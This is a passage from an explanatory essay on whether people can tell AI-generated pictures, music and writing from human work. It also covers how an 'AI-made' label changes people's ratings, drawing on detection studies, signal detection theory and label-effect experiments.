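Five people got 49 of the 50 right. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of being right on each picture would do that about three times in ten billion attempts, so luck doesn't explain these scores. Skill might, but Chen and colleagues note that some respondents may have seen discussions of the test beforehand. A second test with new pictures would help to show whether these five were skilled.

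### Sensitivity and bias

The percentage of correct answers combines how well people can see a difference with how readily they answer "human" when unsure. It also depends on the proportion of human and AI works. In the invented library exhibition, which had nineteen paintings and one AI picture, a visitor who marked nothing as machine-made would score 95 per cent without looking at any of them.

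Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separately measures how well a viewer can tell human pictures from AI pictures and how readily the viewer answers "human". Suppose that each picture gives a viewer an impression of how human it looks. The impressions from human pictures form a bell curve, and those from AI pictures form another of the same width, centred lower. The viewer answers "human" whenever the impression is above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres.

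Two numbers are enough to work out both. In Alexander's test, people called human pictures human 63 per cent of the time and AI pictures human 42 per cent of the time. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

- d' = z(0.63) − z(0.42) = 0.33 − (−0.20) = 0.53
- c = −[z(0.63) + z(0.42)] / 2 = −(0.33 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.065, or about −0.07

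A d' of zero would mean that people could not tell the two kinds of picture apart. At 0.53, the curves overlap heavily. If you drew one human-made and one AI picture at random, the human-made one would look more human about 65 per cent of the time. A negative c means that people leaned towards answering "human", and at −0.07 they did so only very slightly. These figures are averages over thousands of people and fifty pictures, so they do not describe any particular viewer.

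Razak (2026), in *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, gave 33 high-school art students six human and six AI works. They were right 59.8 per cent of the time overall but exactly 50 per cent of the time on the AI works, which Razak calls equivalent to random guessing. To reach 59.8 per cent overall, however, the students must have called about 70 per cent of the human works human, against 50 per cent of the AI works, so they were not guessing at random. They could tell the two apart about as well as Alexander's readers (d' of about 0.51) but were more inclined to answer "human" (c of about −0.26).

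A very low score at spotting fakes does not by itself mean that people do worse than guessing. In *DF26* (2026), a study of video, viewers correctly identified only 25.2 per cent of the clips from one generator as fake, but they also called 24.0 per cent of the real clips fake. If they had seen no difference between real and fake clips, they would have caught about 24 per cent of the fakes, so they did only slightly better than guessing.

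### Newer generators

Alexander's pictures date from 2024, and generators have improved since. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, that US adults identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney as AI-generated about 71 per cent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 per cent of the time. The lower rate is near chance if people also call real images AI about half the time, but well above chance if they rarely do.

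Other recent results vary too much to give a single detection rate for AI images, even within one year. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people sorted real photographs from a curated set of Midjourney images and got 54 per cent right. People did far better in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which tested them on photographic portraits generated in July 2025. A reanalysis of that test, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), puts accuracy at 85.7 per cent for the real photographs and 84.7 per cent for the AI portraits. Portraits from ChatGPT-4o were harder to spot (80.4 per cent) than those from Google's Imagen 3 (88.9 per cent).

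The sensitivities below follow from the published percentages.

| Source | Material | Human or real work called human or real | AI work called human or real | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Art, 2024 | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| Razak | Art | 70% | 50% | 0.51 | −0.26 |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | Photographic portraits | 86% | 15% | 2.09 | −0.02 |
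| *DF26* | Video, one generator | 76% | 75% | 0.04 | −0.69 |

Most of these newer tests use photographs or video, so they measure whether people can tell if something was ever in front of a camera, rather than whether a painter made a painting. There is less evidence on paintings. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) showed 356 people six paintings of human figures, each next to a version that Stable Diffusion 3.5 had generated from a description of the painting and sometimes from the painting itself. People picked out the AI version 54.9 per cent of the time, which is significantly better than chance but corresponds to a d' of only about 0.17.

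This average combines very different results for the six pairs. People did better than chance on three and no better than chance on a fourth. On the other two, most people (60.1 and 67.4 per cent) mistook the human painting for the AI one. As with Noll's Mondrian, they saw a difference but misread it. An average near 50 per cent can therefore mean that people see no difference, or that they see one and misread it about half the time.

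Results for written work are at least as close to chance. Readers in Porter and Machery's poetry experiment correctly identified the source of 47 per cent of poems, and dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports a similar failure with fiction.

### Gajewska's pairs and single pictures

Gajewska's 46 judges correctly picked the AI picture from a pair 75.2 per cent of the time, and were right about single pictures only 46.4 per cent of the time. Gajewska rightly suggests that pairs are easier because a judge can look for the less convincing of the two, but the format alone does not explain a fall to 46.4 per cent. Under signal detection theory, a score of 75.2 per cent on pairs corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.96, and unbiased judges with that sensitivity should get about 68 per cent of single pictures right.

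The more likely explanation is that the judges saw different pictures, and saw only three, each on its own. Half the judges recognised a human digital artwork as human, and 67 per cent recognised an AI picture of teddy bears mixing chemicals as AI. Only 22 per cent recognised an AI picture of a melancholy golden retriever in a diner, in the style of Edward Hopper. The average was near chance mostly because of the retriever picture. Without it, the judges would have scored 59 per cent.

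Accuracy varied just as much from pair to pair. Judges were right half the time when comparing a dog in an astronaut suit with a painting of a cat, but 93.5 per cent of the time when comparing Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* with DALL-E 2's transformation of it. Many of them probably already knew the answer because *The Kiss* is so famous.

Gajewska concludes that AI systems can produce work "meeting the criteria of creative intelligence", arguing that they satisfy both parts of Boden's criterion because judges could not reliably tell the pictures apart and rated the AI ones as highly. But the judges could tell them apart in the format with more pictures. The ratings came from four other pictures, two AI and two human. Judges preferred the AI picture in one matched pair and the human picture in the other, both by significant margins. These preferences roughly cancelled out, which is weak evidence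 of equal quality. A study with 4,600 judges and 400 pictures could fix these problems, but it would not show that a machine that meets Boden's criterion is creative, a distinction Pease and Colton had already pointed out.

### Music

The most widely reported figure about AI music comes from the streaming service Deezer. In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries, and Deezer (2025) announced that 97 per cent could not tell AI music from human music. The tracks were all rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). AI software had generated two of them, and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

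O'Brien, an editor at The Verge, found that Deezer had counted people as failing unless they were right about all three tracks. A listener who judged each track correctly 80 per cent of the time would still fail almost half the time. People tossing a coin for each track would pass 12.5 per cent of the time, so a 3 per cent pass rate looks worse than guessing, but a bias towards answering "human" could produce it. Listeners who heard no difference and called any track AI one time in five would get all three right about 3 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Or people may have heard differences but mistaken the human track, a fifty-five-year-old recording, for the artificial one. Because the 97 per cent failure rate fits either explanation, it is of little use as a measure of what people can hear.

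Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a much more careful test in *Echoes of Humanity*. Instead of generating their own AI songs, they collected ones that users of the AI music service Suno had posted on Reddit. They paired these with songs by independent musicians from a collection gathered in 2019, before such services existed. Each listener heard four pairs, two random and two that software had matched for similarity. A fifth pair, used as an attention check, contained the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song that opened with a statement that it was not a human song. After exclusions, 308 listeners remained.

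Listeners heard pairs of songs without being told that exactly one song in each pair was AI-generated. In 43 per cent of answers, they said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they could not tell. When they picked one song as AI, they were right 53 per cent of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance, 66 per cent for similar pairs, and 75 per cent for similar pairs with lyrics. Similarity probably helps because two songs in the same genre with the same instruments have fewer irrelevant differences to distract the listener.

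Figueiredo and colleagues say that similarity causes better detection, since they randomised which pairs each listener heard. But the similar pairs contained different songs from the random pairs, and the random set had only ten songs. When their statistical model allows for some pairs being harder than others, the effect of similarity is much less certain (p = 0.10). The effects of the listener's background seem more certain. People who had played an instrument for over ten years or already knew about AI music did better, while older people did worse. Listeners who mentioned the vocals or technical features of the sound were also more likely to be right.

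Some strong claims about machine music rest on small listening tests. In *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026), twenty trained musicians compared one machine piece with one by Beethoven. Nine thought the Beethoven was the human piece, nine thought the machine's was, and two were unsure. The paper presents this even split as a strong sign that expert listeners cannot tell the model's music from Beethoven's. However, eighteen votes are consistent with anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of such musicians choosing correctly, and the test covered only one pair of pieces.

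### What moves the results

Alexander's readers relied too much on style, although he had warned them about it. Given an even mixture of human and AI pictures in nineteenth-century styles, they would have called 75 per cent human, but only 31 per cent in an even mixture of digital pictures. They took every Impressionist picture for human work except a village scene by Gauguin, which was the only one painted by a person. Judging by style is sensible where most oil paintings are by people, but it led to mistakes in this test because each style was split nearly evenly between human and AI work.

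Removing pictures with obvious defects makes any test harder, and an experimenter can go further by removing the pictures that people reliably identify. *Where does the bias begin?*, a study of how labels affect judgement, first ran a test to find AI paintings that people could not reliably identify, and kept 94 of them. This was reasonable, because a study of labels needs pictures that do not contradict the label. But a finding that people can't identify those 94 paintings would only reflect how they were chosen. Alexander's screening was milder, since he looked for visible faults and did not discard pictures that people had guessed correctly.

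It is less clear whether taking longer helps. People took about seven seconds per answer in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, by van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, 137 students went through 100 pairs of thumbnail-size paintings in about five minutes and still spotted DALL-E 2's work slightly more often than chance. Figueiredo's listeners spent three minutes on each pair, and those who spent longer did slightly better, though the effect may be due to chance. But in *DF26*, correct answers were quicker than wrong ones, with medians of 6.5 and 8.7 seconds. These results don't settle the question, because people chose their own pace and probably spent longer on the hard cases. To test it, an experimenter would have to assign time limits at random.

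Art training does not consistently help people tell AI art from human art. Artists had an advantage of a few points in Alexander's test, but van Hees and colleagues found no significant link between art experience and detection. In Huang and colleagues' study, only the group with *some* art education beat chance. Teaching people how generators go wrong does seem to work. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) cites an experiment with synthetic faces in which three kinds of training all improved accuracy. Alexander's respondents who looked for errors or odd textures scored about 62 per cent, against 59 for those who treated good or creative art as human. Respondents who took technical brilliance as a sign of AI scored about 59, as did those who took it as a sign of a human.

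When the human works are famous, people can identify them from memory instead of judging how they look. Van Hees and colleagues avoided this by using lesser-known paintings by famous artists. But people who don't recognise a famous painting can still take it for AI. In Huang and colleagues' study, 67.4 per cent of people did so with one painting, which was Grant Wood's *American Gothic* if the pairs were numbered in the order in which the paintings are listed. In Alexander's test, 60 per cent thought that a painting by Ingres was AI, perhaps because the Greek letters for "Homer" on a temple look like gibberish to someone reading them as English.

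### What a near-chance result establishes

If a large group of people scores close to 50 per cent on many varied pictures, and they don't consistently misjudge any large group of those pictures, then they could make little use of any differences between machine and human art in the time they had. This matters in practice because people scrolling through pictures online look at them at least as quickly. It is also an achievement for the technology, which could not have produced such pictures a decade ago.

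AI-generated pictures can contain clues that people miss. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports that AI models are now better than people at identifying such pictures. In music, Deezer says that 97 per cent of listeners cannot tell AI tracks from human ones, yet it tags AI tracks using its own detection software. Near-chance results also go out of date, because people are still learning what AI work looks like and the generators keep changing. A score from 2024 describes a particular set of pictures and a public that had seen less AI art.

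A near-chance result also gives very little evidence of how a picture was made. If Ines's generator had stored a photograph of a real ferry and printed it unchanged, visitors to the library could not have told it from human work either, because a person took the photograph. Someone would have to search the training images for that ferry to rule this out, since testing more visitors would not reveal the copying.

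## What changes when people are told that a machine made the work?

People often cannot tell machine work from human work, so experimenters can mislead them about how a picture was made. In the usual experiment, researchers show everyone the same picture, tell a random half that a person made it, and tell the rest that a machine did. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in taste and temperament, so a consistent difference between their ratings, called the *label effect*, must come from the description. Comparing ratings of human paintings with ratings of AI pictures would not isolate this effect, because the pictures would differ as well as the labels.

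In *Where does the bias begin?*, 65 people rated AI-generated paintings in pairs, and the experimenters described one painting in each pair as human-made. They swapped the descriptions for half of the participants, so each painting carried each label equally often. Other experiments give each person a single work, and some add a third group who see no label. People guess who made unlabelled work, so that group is not a neutral baseline. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, found Amazon reviewers complaining that AI had written books that had no AI label.

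### Pictures

In one experiment that Gajewska summarises, people rated paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they believed that AI had made them, and all four differences were small. Later experiments have mostly pointed the same way. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined them in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for pooling separate studies. He sorted the measurements into three groups according to what people had judged:

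| What people judged | Studies | Measurements | Pooled label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as colour and shape | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotion and valuation, such as beauty, awe and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
| Knowledge and meaning, such as intent, skill and creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

By the usual convention, a small effect is a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between the groups' average ratings, and a moderate one is about 0.5. A randomly chosen person who believed the human label would rate the work higher than a randomly chosen person who believed the AI label about 56 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.2, and about 64 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.5. So the AI label makes people somewhat less likely to find a picture profound or skilful, and only slightly less likely to enjoy it.

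The effect on perception is the most surprising of the three. In *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), De Rooij says the bias can even affect how colourful or vivid an image appears. But only six studies measured this, and people who disapprove of a picture may mark it down on every scale, including vividness, without seeing it as any duller. Asking viewers to match a colour in the picture to a set of samples would better test whether they see it differently.

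The results also varied between studies by more than chance would explain, even after de Rooij allowed for several differences between them. He concluded that the bias is probably not a fixed feature of how people look at art. It was stronger in older people and in online experiments. Compared with abstract pictures, pictures of recognisable things showed a smaller bias in judgements of meaning but a larger one in emotional response. De Rooij takes the age difference as a sign that resistance may fade, as it did with photography. That is possible, but studies done over a few years can't show whether today's young viewers will stay tolerant as they age.

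De Rooij also objects that many of the experiments present AI as an artist working alone, whereas most artists who use it treat it as a material. A "made by AI" label may therefore provoke more hostility than an accurate account of how Ines made her ferry picture.

### Writing

The largest body of evidence on writing does not support that last suggestion. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2026), by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reported 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In most of them, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT and could believe whatever the experimenters told them about who wrote it. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, so a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7 with the label. A trade summary,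 *The authenticity penalty*, puts the average effect at 0.24 standard deviations, with a significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments.

Raj and his co-authors tried to eliminate the effect. They varied the form, the narrator and the emotional tone, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They asked some readers to judge coherence instead of artistry, had others first read about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI, and gave the program a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably removed the effect. Readers marked a story down just as much when they believed a person had written it with AI as when they believed AI had written it alone. Ratings also fell for prize-winning stories that people had written, so the quality of ChatGPT's prose does not explain the drop. If pictures work the same way, a card stressing how much Ines had done would not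 have helped her.

In every experiment that measured authenticity, readers thought the AI-labelled writing was less authentic. Controlling for perceived authenticity shrank the label effect from −0.327 to −0.034, which was no longer significant. Raj and his co-authors conclude that people value the writing less because they see it as less authentic. This explains less than it seems to, because "authentic" can mean little more than "really by a person", and readers who have just been told that a machine wrote the story may only be repeating what the label said.

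Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested the effect of author labels using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in ninety-nine styles. They took thirty of these versions from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same thirty styles. They showed 556 people five pairs each and asked which passage better matched the named style. One group saw no author labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so GPT-4's version appeared under Queneau's name. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

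| Judges | Chose GPT-4's version, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's versions. Correct labels lowered that preference by 7.5 points, and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. The bias is the difference between the two labelled conditions, 13.7 points. Swapping changes the labels on both passages, so this figure should be larger than the effect of relabelling one passage alone. Some people may also have favoured a famous writer over an unknown one, whatever they thought of machines. Haverals and Martin ruled this out for the AI judges by repeating the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they did not repeat it with people.

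Haverals and Martin suggest that the AI models picked up their bias from human writing and from training on human preferences. If so, a judge with no job to protect and no wish to hear from another person can still penalise work labelled as AI-made, just from having learned how people talk about machine writing. Developers who use AI models to grade creative work would be wise to hide the author's identity from those models.

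Not every experiment finds that the label changes ratings. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summer stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, credited to "J. Taylor" (an American short fiction writer), to Claude, or to no one. Among the 254 readers who remained after exclusions, the label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on willingness to recommend the story. These ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 for J. Taylor, 4.52 for Claude and 4.37 for the story with no author. But readers thought the story had taken much longer to write when it was credited to J. Taylor, with typical estimates of 148 minutes, compared with 6 for Claude.

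### Why the results differ

Todasco and Cesare's result conflicts with the larger series much less than it seems to. Their AI label lowered the average rating by 4 per cent, or 0.14 standard deviations. With so few readers, this result is compatible with anything from a penalty of about 0.45 standard deviations to a bonus of about 0.17, a range that includes the penalty of 0.24 found in the 16 experiments. If the true effect were 0.24, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in three. Todasco and Cesare also say that they had too few people to find small effects.

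The effect also seems to depend on whether people can compare the work with a human one. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports one experiment in which 250 people rated art on a scale and another in which 102 people chose between two works. People preferred human art when choosing, but the ratings did not reliably show this preference. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) reports a similar pattern with synopses. When readers saw who had written each synopsis, they marked the AI ones down by 6 per cent, while scores for the human ones barely changed. When readers believed that AI had written all of them, they marked both kinds down for readability, but some were also impressed that a machine could write so well. Readers with no human work to prefer may instead compare the story with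 what they expected of a machine.

Experimenters also name different people as the human author. Queneau is a celebrated stylist and J. Taylor is not a known writer, so the two "human" labels are not really the same treatment. Some readers don't take in the label. Of Todasco and Cesare's original 300 participants, 43 could not correctly say who had supposedly written the story they had read.

The size of the effect also depends on whether people only give an opinion or have to give up money or time. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew that ChatGPT had. Abel and Johnson stopped the story in the middle and asked readers how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of dull transcription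 they would do for it. They then drew a price at random and held readers to their answers, so readers had a reason to be honest.

Readers who knew that ChatGPT wrote the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but they offered almost exactly as much money and work to read the ending, and spent about as long reading. Even people who said they would pay more for human writing did not. Abel and Johnson conclude that the bias may not carry over into behaviour. The stakes were small, though, and someone halfway through a story may want to know what happens regardless of who wrote it. Readers choosing a new novel in a bookshop might behave differently.

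### Four possible causes

The simplest explanation is that people like a work less when they think it took little effort. Todasco and Cesare's readers inferred less effort from the AI label, and those who guessed longer writing times enjoyed the story more, even among readers who believed Claude had written it (a correlation of 0.37). But enjoying a story may also lead people to suppose that it took longer to write. And although the label cut the estimated time by a factor of 23, it hardly changed the ratings. If effort mattered a great deal, the ratings should have fallen sharply, unless something else about the AI label made up for it. An experimenter could test this by keeping the author the same and telling some readers that the work took five minutes and others that it took a month.

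Another explanation is that many people believe only humans can be creative and resist anything that threatens this belief. In *Defending humankind*, Kobe Millet and colleagues reported four experiments with 1,708 people, using music and paintings. People thought the same work was less creative when it was labeled as AI-made, and they felt less awe as a result. According to PsyPost (2023), only participants who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human showed this bias in the third experiment.

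That is good evidence that the belief is correlated with the penalty, but Millet's team measured people's beliefs and did not change them. People who hold this belief may also dislike technology or care more about artists, and either could explain the penalty. The finding also doesn't show that the penalty is irrational. Someone who thinks that only people can be creative ought to rate a machine's painting as less creative. Whether that person is prejudiced depends on whether the belief is reasonable.

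People may also go to art for contact with another person. This would explain an early result in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023). The AI label made no difference to ratings of short pieces on subjects such as the moon landing and Amelia Earhart, but it slightly lowered ratings of poems about regret, memory and impermanence, mostly when the poems were in the first person. But in the later experiments, the choice between first and third person made no consistent difference. And if people only wanted a person to be involved, they should have been kinder than they were to stories that a person had written with AI.

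Some indirect evidence supports the idea. PsyPost reports that people who thought a work was AI-generated felt less awe at it and, as a result, less empathy. In *Where does the bias begin?*, the gap between AI-labelled and human-labelled paintings narrowed when each painting came with an interpretive text of about thirty words. The text increased people's interest in the AI-labelled paintings more than it increased their immediate pleasure. Perhaps viewers normally assume that an artist meant something and look for it, but give up sooner when they believe there was no artist. The text would then supply a meaning they had stopped looking for. But a good wall text might make almost any neglected picture more interesting, so the result may have another explanation.

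The last explanation is moral. Companies have trained image generators on artists' work without asking or paying the artists, and many people think this is wrong. In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, Ionela Bara describes testing whether knowing about the training changes people's reactions. Her team showed 100 people forty AI pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of the participants first read a short, neutral account of how an image generator learns from a large set of artworks and their descriptions. They found the pictures as attractive as the other half did, but less morally acceptable, especially when someone made money or won acclaim from them. In a second experiment, hearing that some of the pictures had sold or won praise did not reduce the moral objection.

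So moral objections probably explain little of the drop in liking, at least in Bara's experiment, where people seem to have treated the two separately. They may matter more when people decide what to buy or support. Of the 36.6 per cent of Abel and Johnson's readers who said they would pay more for human writing, 63.9 per cent mentioned writers' livelihoods and 32.5 per cent mentioned ethical or environmental concerns about AI, though the most common reason, at 81.1 per cent, was that human writing is more meaningful. But since these readers did not offer more for it, their reasons are better evidence of what they approve of than of what influences their behaviour.

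### Is the label effect a prejudice?

Suppose the library visitors rated the ferry picture lower after the librarian put up her card than they had before. Some people would say the card had prejudiced the visitors, and others would say it had informed them.

The argument that this change is prejudice starts from the fact that the picture stayed the same. A visitor who admired the green of the hull learns nothing about the green by being told that a machine made it. Haverals and Martin provide the best evidence for this side, because they asked people which passage better matched a style, rather than which they admired or who deserved praise. Whether a passage is a good imitation of Cockney does not depend on who wrote it, yet the label changed people's answers. Readers had both passages in front of them, and those who saw no labels slightly preferred GPT-4's. So even if an unsure reader sensibly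 treats Queneau's name as a hint about quality, the hint pulled people away from what they would otherwise have concluded.

The persistence of the effect also looks like prejudice. In Raj's experiments, readers did not soften their judgments of AI writing after reading about the AI's emotional abilities or learning that a person had worked on the story. Both should have helped if readers marked the writing down because they doubted that a machine could understand feelings, since people who are using information usually respond to more of it.

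Knowing about the maker also changes how people judge human art, and people generally accept this. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* notes that people respond differently to a painting when they learn about the artist's life, the intended message or the skill involved, and that this tends to increase their understanding and interest more than their pleasure. Authorship can also be a reasonable guide to what a work means. Abel and Johnson's story was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, and readers who knew that ChatGPT had written it were 8.5 percentage points more likely to predict that he would use AI himself and be happier with the result. They read the story as the work of an author with an interest in the outcome.

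The label effect also seems to need some thought, which is some evidence against knee-jerk prejudice. When participants in *Where does the bias begin?* had to hold a four-digit number in mind while looking at each painting, the label made much less difference. Bara's team likewise found no strong automatic tendency to associate AI art with "bad". But people can also reason their way into a prejudice, so these findings don't rule prejudice out.

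Forgery is the obvious comparison. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius hailed *The Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer, and a museum in Rotterdam bought it. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed that he had painted it. The philosopher Alfred Lessing thought that such a discovery should not change our view of a picture's beauty, since the picture looks the same. The philosopher Denis Dutton argued that a work of art is also the result of a performance, and that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. Imitating Vermeer's way of painting light in the 1930s was a much smaller achievement than inventing it in the 1660s, however good the result looks.

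Both of them seem to be right, but about different judgements. The confession was no reason to think the colours worse, but it was an excellent reason to stop calling the picture original. It also helped people see the picture better, since many viewers now think the faces look like they belong to the 1930s. The anger at being deceived does not carry over to AI art that is openly labelled. Van Meegeren lied, but nobody is deceived when a picture openly carries an AI label, and in most label experiments only the experimenter lies to the viewers.

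Plagiarism shows even more clearly that judging a work is separate from judging who deserves credit for it. If a teacher discovers that a student copied a fine poem from a forgotten poet, she will fail the student and credit the poet, but she has no reason to think less of the poem. Similarly, learning that a generator made the ferry picture is a good reason to reconsider who chose the fog, and perhaps to give some of the credit to a painter of harbours, but not to find the fog less beautiful. Viewers also can't tell from an AI label whether the program copied a picture, combined thousands of them or followed detailed instructions from Ines. Exposure to earlier work is not by itself evidence of plagiarism, for a program or a student.

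The label effect is therefore partly a proper use of information and partly a prejudice, and the balance depends on what people are asked to judge. It can be reasonable to give a work lower marks for skill, effort or intended meaning because a machine made it, but lower marks for colour or for matching a style are hard to defend. De Rooij's meta-analysis found a larger effect on meaning, where the label is most relevant, and smaller effects on perception and feeling. Much of this evidence supports the view that people use the label reasonably, but the smaller effects should have been close to zero if people used it only where it was relevant. Liking is harder to classify, because people may reasonably like a thing partly for where it came from.

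This also weakens the argument from persistence. A mother who gets a birthday letter from her daughter will like it less if she learns that a program wrote it, and learning how emotionally sophisticated the program is won't change her mind. She wanted a letter from her daughter and wasn't using authorship to judge the prose. Readers who want a poem from a person have a similar but weaker claim, since they have never met the poet. Blind testing removes the effect of this preference as well as that of prejudice, which is right if the question is how good the words are.

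None of this measures the machine's ability. In a label experiment, both groups judge the same work, made by the same process, so the lower ratings can't be a response to anything the machine did worse. A critic who withdraws praise for a program's sonata after learning its origin may have a good reason, such as a belief that the program only rearranged other people's phrases. If true, that would be relevant to the program's intelligence, but someone would have to examine the program to find out.

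## What do people conclude about the maker when they like a work?

Outside the laboratory, pictures and poems often carry no label, and people decide for themselves whether a person or a machine made them. This *believed authorship* matters to the argument about intelligence because someone who loves a machine's picture but thinks a painter made it has not formed any opinion of the machine.

### Favourites in Alexander's test

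After sorting the fifty pictures into human and AI work, Alexander's readers could also name their favourite. Chen and colleagues looked at the 9,152 people who named a favourite and judged who made it. Of these, 76.6 per cent judged their favourite to be human-made. People with other favourites judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6 per cent of the time.

The people who chose a picture as their favourite might simply have been readier to call any picture human. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues used a method called fixed effects. They estimated the chance that a person would call a picture human from how often that person called pictures human and how often respondents called that picture human, then checked whether favourites exceeded the estimate. The most popular favourite, for example, was an AI picture, *Riverside Cafe*, which 69 per cent of respondents called human. That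 was 17 points above the average of about 52 per cent for all the pictures. Suppose a respondent called only 42 per cent of pictures human, 10 points below average. The estimated chance of that person calling *Riverside Cafe* human would be about 52 + 17 − 10, or 59 per cent. If it was also the person's favourite, the chance was 22.1 points higher on average, or about 81 per cent.

The difference was positive for all fifty pictures, ranging from 5 to 38 points. Even for *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture that only 9 per cent of other people took for human work, the figure among its fans was 22 per cent. The difference was also about the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so it can't be due to people recognising good human painting. AI pictures were slightly more common among the favourites than among the rest. Liking a picture was therefore a very weak sign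 that a machine had made it, yet people were much more likely to think a human had made the pictures they liked.

The published percentages show how all the favourites divide up:

| | Believed human-made | Believed AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made favourite | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Human-made favourite | 38.5% | 5.9% |

More than half of the respondents preferred an AI picture to everything else in the test, but about two thirds of those people thought a person had made it. Only the 17.5 per cent who liked an AI picture best and believed AI had made it come close to knowingly accepting a machine's work, and even they might have given all the credit to the person who wrote the prompt.

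The pattern is clearest among people who dislike AI art. Alexander asked respondents to rate AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 to 5. Of those who named and judged a favourite, 1,106 gave AI art the lowest rating. In this group, 47 per cent had chosen an AI-made favourite, and 80 per cent of those believed a human had made it. Among the people who rated AI art most highly, 60 per cent had chosen an AI-made favourite, and 56 per cent of those believed a human had made it.

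People who hated AI art did better than average on the test, so an inability to spot AI pictures does not explain this. Part of the explanation is that the AI pictures they chose looked more human to other respondents too. On average, 54 per cent of other respondents took these pictures for human work, compared with 38 per cent for the AI pictures that enthusiasts chose. The rest is that the two groups judged the same picture differently. When both had the same AI-made favourite, those who disliked AI art were about 9 percentage points more likely to think it human.

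These people could think that AI art is mostly bad and still love an exception without being hypocrites, and Alexander had picked out good examples. Their choices count against the view that no AI picture could look good to them, but they don't show that these people had accepted a machine as an artist, since most of them didn't know that a machine had made the pictures they praised.

### Porter and Machery's poems

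Poetry provides a useful check, because in the best-known experiment people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, which reports two experiments. They took five short, not very famous poems by each of ten poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, already an old model at the time, to write short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each, so the AI poems did not benefit from human selection.

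In their first experiment, Porter and Machery randomly assigned one poet to each of 1,634 people, who read the five real poems and five imitations for that poet, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The readers identified the author correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The five poems they were least likely to think a human wrote were all by real poets, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2024).

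The second experiment used ten poems. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and five were ChatGPT's imitations of the other poets. Another 696 people rated each poem from 1 to 7 on fourteen qualities, such as beauty, rhythm, originality and how moving it was. Porter and Machery told a third of them that each poem was by a named poet, told another third that an AI program had written it, and told the rest nothing. People told that AI wrote the poems gave lower ratings on thirteen of the fourteen qualities, whoever had written them. People told nothing rated the overall quality of ChatGPT's poems higher, at 5.30 on average, against 4.18 for the human ones.

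Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems because those poems were easier to understand. When readers in the first experiment explained their guesses, they complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense. They seem to have mistaken difficulty for a machine's incoherence. They also expected to like human poetry better, so when they enjoyed a poem, they concluded that a person had written it.

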